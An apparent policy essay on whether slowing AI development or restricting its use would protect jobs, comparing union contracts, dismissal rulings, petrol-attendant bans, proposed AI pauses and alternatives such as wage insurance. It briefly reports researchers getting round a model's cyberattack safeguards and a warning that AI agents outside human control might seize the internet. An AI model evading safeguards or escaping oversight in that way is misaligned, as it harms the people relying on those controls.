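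The government imposed the controls because researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. It lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

No study has measured what the withdrawal did to jobs or pay, but there is evidence on programmers' output. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. Fable 5 had scored 80% on a demanding coding test, compared with 69% for Opus 4.8.

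| Period in 2026 | Share of the 297 programmers' AI-assisted changes that named Fable 5 | All proposed changes per programmer per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0% | 4.8 |
| First three days | 82% | Not reported |
| Suspension | 1% | 5.0 |
| After access returned | 27% | 5.2 |

During the suspension, about three-quarters of these AI-assisted changes named Opus 4.8. The share of changes accepted into a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an uncertainty range of -1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied 1,208 programmers who moved to newer Claude models at five other releases, and the share of their changes that was accepted did not rise.

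The measure leaves little room for improvement, because more than nine in ten changes were already being accepted before Fable 5 existed. In a sample that Hua checked, programmers had approved 95% of the accepted changes themselves. Acceptance therefore shows that the programmer was satisfied with the code, but not how good the code was or how long it took. A better model might have saved hours without affecting these figures.

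Hua suspects that programmers mostly give AI work that the older model can already do. If that is true of other office work, withholding the next model would at first do little to protect jobs, because employers could replace people with the models they already have. Workers would also lose little productivity.

Nineteen days is a short time, though, and an employer could hardly have redesigned anyone's job around Fable 5 in three days. Better models seem to matter more over longer periods. Hua cites research in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by about 8%, and Demirer and colleagues found larger gains with each generation of coding tools.

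Much of the harm from the withdrawal fell on customers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual right to a remedy. According to an opinion piece from CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, European and Asian customers are now looking for more predictable suppliers, and Chinese models appeal to them because anyone can download and keep them. Hua's records can't be used to test this claim because they identify only Claude models. But an employer using AI to save on wages would have had several alternatives.

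The order did not stop development. According to the release dates in Hua's study, Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, and Opus 5 in July.

### Union contracts on ports and film sets

American dockworkers have won some of the best-known limits on automation. In October 2024 they struck for three days at 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, shutting down container traffic there for the first time since the 1970s. *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts* (Rojas, 2026) explains that a port strike is powerful because ships, containers and trucks all back up when the cranes stop, and each hour costs more than the last. Employers agreed to raise pay by about 62% over six years, and the two sides settled their dispute over automation the following January.

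The resulting contract bans only cranes that need no human operator, according to Rojas. This may protect fewer jobs than it appears to. Suppose each crane has its own operator, and new equipment lets one person supervise three cranes from an office. The port could then cut two-thirds of its operators and still have a person in charge of every crane. The number of jobs that survive therefore depends on staffing rules as well as the ban.

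The large pay rise shows how much bargaining power dockworkers have, but it isn't evidence that limiting automation raises pay. Shipping companies and their customers pay for the higher wages and slower automation. Shipping companies can send some cargo through other ports, but they can't serve New York from a terminal in Asia, so dockworkers are less exposed to foreign competition than call centre staff are.

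Hollywood's writers and actors won the first major union contracts covering generative AI after long strikes in 2023. Under the writers' contract, studios could not treat AI as an author or require writers to use it, and had to tell writers if any material they received came from AI. A writer could choose to use AI if the studio agreed. The actors' contract required consent and payment when a studio made a digital replica of a performer. If a replica did work that would have taken an actor five days, the studio generally owed five days' pay.

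That last rule removes much of the incentive to replace an actor with a copy, because the copy saves little on wages. It gives less protection to actors whom the studio never hires. For artificial performers not based on a particular person, the 2023 contract mainly required studios to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

The terms could not guarantee enough work. Television writing jobs fell by about 40% in the 2023–24 season, mainly because of the strike and because studios were commissioning fewer series. These other causes make it impossible to tell from employment figures how many jobs the AI terms saved. Writers and actors also gave up income to win the terms, since the writers went without studio work for 148 days and the actors for 118.

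### Limits on dismissal in New York and China

New York State agencies may not use AI in ways that displace workers or affect existing collective agreements, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Taxpayers bear the cost if an agency could have provided the same service with fewer people. The restrictions don't cover private employers, and no published study has measured the rules' effect on state jobs.

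Chinese law lets an employer dismiss someone if a major change in circumstances makes the employment contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a private company had used this rule to dismiss a worker who collected map data, after it automated the work with AI. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's choice, not an event beyond its control. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou took a similar view of a private technology company that had dismissed an employee after AI took over his work and he refused another job at much lower pay.

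These rulings make it more expensive to dismiss a worker whose job has been automated, but companies can still automate the work. A lawful dismissal on these grounds usually costs one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful one costs twice as much unless the worker gets the job back. For someone with eight years' service, the difference is eight months' pay. If AI does the job for half the worker's salary, the company recovers that difference in 16 months.

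The protection therefore works somewhat like a one-off automation tax paid to the displaced worker. It gives people money while they look for other work, without the government having to identify every use of AI in advance. But it is worth most to employees with long service, and a company can avoid it entirely by not replacing people who leave.

### What a ban on self-service petrol preserved

New Jersey has barred drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. Oregon adopted a similar ban in 1951 and lifted it statewide only in 2023. Both states justified their bans mainly on safety grounds, but the bans also kept attendants employed to do work that customers elsewhere did themselves.

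Self-service reduced employment at gas stations. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used US census records from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than comparable full-service stations. By that estimate, a ban on self-service preserves about one job in four at a station that would otherwise have switched.

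Drivers paid for the attendants' jobs through higher gasoline prices. In *The Impact of Self-Service Bans in the Retail Gasoline Market*, Johnson and Romeo (2000) estimated that the bans raised prices by a few cents a gallon. If the increase is 4 cents, a station that sells 1.2 million gallons a year charges its customers an extra $48,000, while a full-time attendant at $16 an hour earns about $33,000 a year. The extra cost isn't all waste, because some drivers value the service, especially in bad weather or if they have a disability.

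The ban preserved a particular job without making it well paid. It probably did less for total employment, because many attendants could have found other low-paid work. Few people will drive to another state to save a few cents a gallon, so the ban was harder to avoid than limits on AI would often be. An insurer, for example, can send its paperwork abroad at almost no cost.

### Why most restrictions apply to use

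Workers and governments usually restrict technology where they have power over it. Dockworkers can strike against the companies that run the ports, but they have no such power over the factories that build cranes. Italy's regulator could have ChatGPT blocked in Italy, but it had little power over OpenAI's research in California. A court can rule on a dismissal because the worker and employer are known, but establishing which future AI model would put a particular person out of work would be much harder.

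Limits on how a technology is used can also be narrow. A state can require attendants at petrol stations without giving up better engines, and a film union can restrict digital replicas without objecting to AI that removes background noise. By contrast, a limit on AI development would affect both drug research and clerical work.

US export controls on advanced chips come closer to restricting AI development, since they are meant to make it harder for China to train powerful models. Their purpose is national security, and they leave American laboratories free to keep developing AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the most advanced AI from spreading, though they think the United States could regulate AI at home without stifling competition.

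These cases are therefore better evidence about slowing a technology's adoption than about slowing its development. None of them shows what happens to workers when nobody builds better AI for several years.

### Why newcomers may gain nothing

A rule against displacing staff can still let an occupation shrink. Suppose a New York agency employs 1,000 clerks, 5% of them leave each year, and AI takes over their work. If the agency displaces nobody but stops replacing those who leave, it will have about 770 clerks after five years and 600 after ten.

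Making dismissal harder would therefore not help the young people employers are already hiring less often for jobs exposed to AI. Huetsch's findings on unionised jobs suggest it could leave them worse off.

Dockworkers on the US West Coast accepted an open version of this bargain in 1960. Their union allowed employers to introduce labour-saving machinery in return for $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed incomes. The agreement protected fully registered dockworkers against layoffs, but not the casual workers hoping to join them.

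Rules that require a person to do the work help newcomers more, because someone has to fill the job when its holder leaves.

| Restriction | What it protects | How jobs can still disappear | What it offers newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast port contract | A human role in operating cranes | One person supervises several cranes | Some vacancies |
| Hollywood writers' 2023 contract | People's status as authors | Studios commission less or hire fewer writers | Vacancies if studios keep commissioning |
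| New York's rules for agencies | Existing state employees | Agencies don't replace people who leave | Little |
| Chinese dismissal rulings | Existing employees | Firms pay compensation or stop hiring | Little |
| New Jersey's petrol ban | The attendant's work | Stations close or run fewer pumps | Vacancies for as long as the ban lasts |

Such rules are harder to enforce for office work than for petrol pumps. An inspector can see whether an attendant is holding the nozzle, but can't easily tell whether a clerk wrote a report or spent two minutes approving one written by AI. If a law required a human signature on every insurance decision, an insurer could comply by hiring one person to sign 500 a day.

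## Proposals to slow AI and the alternatives to them

The best-known proposals to slow AI development are motivated mainly by safety concerns and would protect jobs only as a side effect. A halt would probably do little for workers in its first year or two, because employers are still finding uses for existing models. It would probably do more after that if other countries joined in. Wage insurance and similar measures can help displaced workers sooner, but they do little for young people who can't get hired.

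### What the proposals would restrict

The most sweeping proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would also cover models already in use. If so, it could affect employers immediately, unlike an ordinary halt to training. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

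Sanders worries about jobs as well as safety. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They had asked ChatGPT to judge which jobs were at risk, so the figure measures exposure and is a poor forecast of job losses.

People inside the industry have also called for slower progress. Staff at AI companies published an open letter on pacing AI development in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He named the risks of losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. His most urgent warning, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*,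 was that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within only six months. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him.

Amodei's second essay, in November, set out five principles for legislation, none of them about employment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses each one: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

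The essay also announced two steps by Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. Neither step would give a worker time to change occupation, and the 14-day wait doesn't stop customers from using the new model.

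Other proposals would let companies train models but restrict their release. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares powerful models to aircraft and proposes compulsory testing by outside experts. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. It could not block a model on the grounds that it would put a million clerks out of work.

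Restrictions on data centres and computer chips have a wider mix of supporters. In December 2025, Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres so that democracy could catch up with AI and the benefits of the technology would not go only to the richest. Local opponents often object to higher electricity prices. Amodei thinks that AI companies should pay for those increases, and that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic fears. He also supports export controls on chips.

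Jobs are often a stated concern only in proposals to limit employers' use of AI. In 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Bills in several other states would protect media workers, schoolteachers or commercial truck drivers. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace people or withholding subsidies from those companies. Some of the laws, however, aim mainly to protect patients and consumers.

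| What the proposal restricts | Example | Main stated ground | What employers could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sanders and Casar's bill; a global pause | Safety, with jobs as a further concern for Sanders | Use existing models, unless the law also covers them |
| Release | Amodei's proposed testing regime | Safety | Use any model that passes |
| Data centres and chips | Sanders's moratorium; export controls | Democratic control and fairness; national security | Use existing models, perhaps at a higher price |
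| Employers' use | Illinois's laws; New York's bills | Jobs; protection of patients and consumers | Use AI for anything the rules don't cover |

### Amodei's remark about jobs

In December 2026 Amodei reportedly went further and linked the pace of AI directly to employment. The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026) reported him as saying that AI deployment may need to slow because of the risk to jobs. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported the weaker claim that employment risks could affect how quickly the United States deploys AI. Neither report quotes him on jobs or describes the occasion, so it is unclear whether he was recommending a slowdown or predicting one.

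The remark is about slowing the adoption of AI, so it does not support halting AI development to save jobs. It fits what Amodei had proposed in June, when he wrote that policy could buy time "by slowing down job loss". He suggested wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and grants for training.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, as writing that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". McCrory was describing the labour market up to July 2026, while Amodei, the CEO, is worried about the next few years, so both could be right.

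### How soon a halt would slow job losses

People who doubt that a halt would protect jobs can point out that employers make little use of the AI they could already buy. In computer occupations, for example, language models could speed up almost all tasks, but recorded use covers only about a third. Brookings attributes the lack of disruption so far mostly to the difficulty of reorganising work, not to the price of AI, labour regulation or workers' bargaining power. If that is right, employers could continue to replace people for years after laboratories stopped training new models.

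The opposite argument is that the unused capabilities of existing models may not be enough to replace workers. Even if software speeds up each of a clerk's tasks, the employer may still need a clerk to check the results, handle exceptions and take responsibility. In that case, existing models might eliminate few jobs however long employers had them, and most displacement would come from later models that could work without supervision.

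The disagreement is about the size of the backlog, meaning the number of jobs that employers could already replace with existing AI but haven't. Suppose the backlog is 300 jobs, better models make another 100 replaceable each year, and employers eliminate a fifth of all the replaceable jobs each year. In the first year, 80 people lose their jobs without a halt, compared with 60 if there is one. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger backlog.

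| Jobs that existing models could replace | Lost in first year, without and with a halt | Lost in five years, without and with a halt | Reduction over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 and 20 | 298 and 67 | 77% |
| 300 | 80 and 60 | 433 and 202 | 53% |
| 900 | 200 and 180 | 836 and 605 | 28% |

In every case, a halt prevents a larger share of job losses the longer it lasts. With a backlog of 300, it prevents a quarter of the job losses in the first year and almost three-quarters of those in the fifth.

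Nobody has measured the size of the backlog. The best AI system in early 2026 could complete only a few percent of whole freelance projects to a professional standard, which suggests the backlog is small. But models have improved a lot since then, and an employer can cut staff before AI can do a whole job. If AI does a third of the work of a 30-person department, the department might need only 20 people. Programmers worked much as before when they lost access to Anthropic's newest model for 19 days, so having the latest model seems to matter little in the short term.

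A halt might also change what employers do with existing AI. Some firms put off large projects because they expect a better model to make the work obsolete, and a halt would remove that reason to wait. Developers who couldn't train new models would still have a strong incentive to make the old ones cheaper and connect them to company databases. Both effects would bring some job losses forward. But firms that have stopped recruiting graduates because they expect AI to do their work in two years might start again if they believed the halt would last. That could help young people much sooner than the table implies.

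The third premise is therefore partly right. Slower AI development would slow the displacement of workers, but that effect could easily begin only after the slowdown had ended.

### What it would take to enforce a slowdown

If one company stops, employers can switch to its rivals. Lotz quotes Amodei's observation that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the leader pauses for a year while a rival four months behind continues at its usual speed, the best model employers can buy stays the same for about four months, then starts improving again once the rival catches up. A pause by one company or country therefore delays the frontier by no more than its lead, although the rival might slow down a little without a leader to copy.

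Amodei accepts this reasoning. In a social media post on 6 December 2026, he opposed a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone but supported a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long. He thought it more realistic to combine strong regulation in democracies with measures to hold China back: export controls, better security at laboratories and action against distillation (training one model on another's answers). He also expects China to slow its own developers somewhat, because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat.

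Under this plan, democracies can slow down only by the part of their lead they can safely give up. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports the CEO's estimate that a global pause would give safety researchers at least another year or two. That could be valuable for research, but if displaced workers moved to other work at the rate American routine workers have, only 3% to 5% of them would do so in that time.

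A pause would be difficult to verify because data centres that train new models can also run old ones. Inspectors can see a data centre's size and measure its electricity use, but they would need access to the chips or the software to know what the computers were doing. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop working. Supporters of a pause can reply that only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, which gives governments a point of control that they lack for most software. Monitoring could begin with those chips and the largest data centres.

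Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. A government can stop a company from publishing a new one, but it can't recall copies that people already have. Employers could keep using these models, and skilled programmers could adapt them to new tasks. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so an American law would do little to stop the release of newer ones.

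These problems matter less for protecting jobs than for preventing a catastrophe. One secret laboratory could release a dangerous model, but it couldn't replace millions of office workers unnoticed. Large employers have lawyers, auditors and staff who might report them, and most probably wouldn't use an illegal model to run payroll. A ban that 90% of employers obeyed might protect most of the jobs it covered.

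Legal competition from abroad threatens jobs more than evasion of AI limits does. An American insurer can obey a limit on AI and still lose customers to a foreign insurer not bound by it. Hospitals, schools and government offices have much less foreign competition. Rules on employers' use of AI are therefore most likely to work in those services and least likely to work in call centres or software.

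### The strongest case on each side

A supporter of slower development can argue that an unnecessary slowdown is easier to correct than the loss of an occupation to AI. A country can speed up again and receive most of the benefits late, but it can't give a 55-year-old back her career. A slowdown also protects people whom other policies miss, including graduates who never get a first job and call centre staff in Manila, and it doesn't require officials to decide which use of AI displaced whom.

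A further, political argument for slowing AI is that workers can strike, bargain and threaten to resign while employers still need them. If AI removes that need before governments have agreed on how to share the gains, workers will have little leverage to demand a share. A delay would be most valuable if workers used it to win lasting rights.

One argument against slowing AI is that it could delay medical advances. Amodei, although he wants slower progress, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, a two-year delay to every model could mean that more people die before treatments arrive, including workers and their families. Employers would meanwhile continue to displace people with existing models, so workers could bear much of the harm from AI while missing much of the benefit.

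A slowdown also provides no income to people who lose their jobs. Amodei argues that rapid growth would make generous support easier to afford, and that governments should accept some inefficiency to protect employment. He thinks the difficulty in an AI economy will be sharing growth, not producing it. This is a good answer if governments do share it, but supporters of a slowdown doubt that they will. Much of the dispute is about how far each side trusts governments to compensate people afterwards.

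### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings sorts the possible responses into four groups. Brakes slow the automation of jobs. Steers influence the choices of employers and workers, for example by encouraging firms to buy AI that assists their staff, or by encouraging young people to train as nurses. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance, reduce the harm to people who lose work. Shifts change the place of paid work in society, through a shorter working week or public ownership of part of the wealth AI creates.

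Under this scheme, a hospital could use AI to read scans as long as it didn't replace the people the law protects. The scheme's brakes don't limit AI development and aren't meant to discourage AI use in general. Several states, following a 2024 California law, now require human judgment in sensitive decisions such as whether an insurer will pay for treatment. Other bills would make employers assess the effects of automation before introducing it, or stop them from making workers train AI on their own voice or art.

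Brookings recommends using all four groups together because they work over different periods. A brake might protect a claims handler's job this year and a steer might lead her daughter into nursing, but neither would help a neighbour who lost his job last month. Money and political attention are limited, however, so governments still have to choose where to start.

### What the alternatives can do

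Wage insurance has some of the best evidence behind it. Under one US scheme, workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade and took lower-paid ones could receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just old enough to qualify with people slightly too young. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself.

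Paying a million people a year the full $10,000 each would cost $10 billion for each year's group, or about 0.03% of American output. But wage insurance pays only people who find another job. It doesn't help a graduate with no previous wage to insure, and it would work badly if AI lowered pay in most occupations at once.

Unemployment benefits help people while they look for work. *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (Gruber, 1997) found that Americans who became unemployed cut their spending on food by about 7% on average, and estimated that the cut would have been more than three times as large without benefits. But most states pay benefits for at most 26 weeks, which is far too short for someone whose occupation is disappearing, and people who have never had a job usually can't claim them.

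Evidence on retraining is mixed. To compare similar workers, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses the fact that some government investigators approved more applications for trade assistance than others. Workers who received assistance, mainly training, earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those who didn't. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade, perhaps because the skills went out of date. Brookings notes that training doesn't create jobs and that American programmes respond poorly to what employers need. It is more hopeful about training for nursing and the building trades, which are short of workers and harder to automate.

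Capital accounts would give everyone a share of the profits from AI. Anthropic has proposed accounts for all Americans, and OpenAI has described a public wealth fund without endorsing a specific plan. At a 4% yearly return, an account would need about $1.1 million to replace a $45,000 salary. Giving $5,000 to each of 270 million adults would cost $1.35 trillion, and each person would receive $200 a year at the same return.

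Smaller payments can still help, and they don't seem to stop people from working. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time.

An automation tax would slow adoption and raise money, and Bill Gates made both arguments for a robot tax almost a decade ago. Economists have tested the idea mostly in models, which support modest, temporary rates. It would be simpler to stop favouring machines in the existing tax system, and officials would not have to decide what counts as AI. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated, also using a model, that setting US taxes on labour and capital at their optimal levels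 would raise employment by about 4%.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want governments to use public purchasing, investment and taxes to encourage AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them. One example is the customer support tool that helped new agents work as well as experienced ones, though an employer could also use it to manage with fewer agents. No government has yet shown that it can identify helpful AI in advance and get companies to build more of it. Still, employers have wide discretion over how they use AI, and a public hospital or school system could start by changing what it buys.

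### Objections to the whole approach

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to trade unions, argues that the root problem is employers' power and that technology is a distraction from it. In its view, workers who can bargain receive part of what new machines produce, while other workers' pay stagnates with or without AI. The best protection would be stronger unions, higher minimum wages and low unemployment. Most of the long decline in labour's share of income came before ChatGPT, which supports this view.

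But bargaining power depends partly on how easily an employer can do without a worker, and AI can make that easier. A union of translators has little leverage if customers can get an adequate translation for free. The workers most exposed to AI are also the least likely to belong to a union, and fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to one, according to Brookings. Building unions in those occupations would take years. Stronger bargaining may also protect existing staff at the expense of newcomers, who have been most affected so far. The institute's argument is a good reason to add bargaining rights to any policy on AI, but it does little to justify ignoring the technology.

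The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that the fear of mass job loss is unfounded, because earlier technologies eliminated many jobs and the economy created more. Its position also fits the labour market of 2026, in which AI has not caused widespread unemployment. Critics usually reply that many displaced workers did not recover even though the national economy did, and that AI may soon be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones.

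Wage insurance and unemployment benefits pay out only when people lose work, so they would cost little extra if AI displaced almost nobody. A slowdown in development would forgo the same progress whether or not the job losses would have come. Uncertainty about job losses therefore favours setting up insurance now. It also makes the case for a slowdown depend more on the risk of very large and lasting losses, which insurance could not cover.

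| Measure | Harm it acts on | How soon it helps | Who bears the cost | Does it help people not yet hired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt to training | Displacement by future models | Little in the first year or two, more later | Everyone who would have used better AI; AI companies | Yes, if employers believe it will last |
| Limits on employers' use | Displacement in the jobs covered | When the law takes effect | Customers and taxpayers | Only if the law requires a person to do the work |
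| Automation tax | Displacement and falling pay | Within a year or two | Buyers, who could receive some of the revenue back | Yes |
| Wage insurance | Lower pay in a new job | On starting the job | Taxpayers | No |
| Unemployment benefits | Loss of income between jobs | Within weeks | Mostly employers, through payroll taxes | Rarely |
| Retraining | Skills that employers no longer want | After one or more years | Taxpayers, and trainees who give up earnings | Yes, if they can enrol |
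| Capital accounts | A falling labour share | Slowly, unless the accounts start large | Taxpayers or owners of AI companies | Yes, but modestly |
| AI designed to assist workers | Displacement by future tools | After several years | Taxpayers, and firms that would save more by replacing people | Possibly |
| Stronger bargaining rights | Employers keeping most of the gains | As workers organise and win contracts | Owners and customers | Not always, since employers may hire fewer people |
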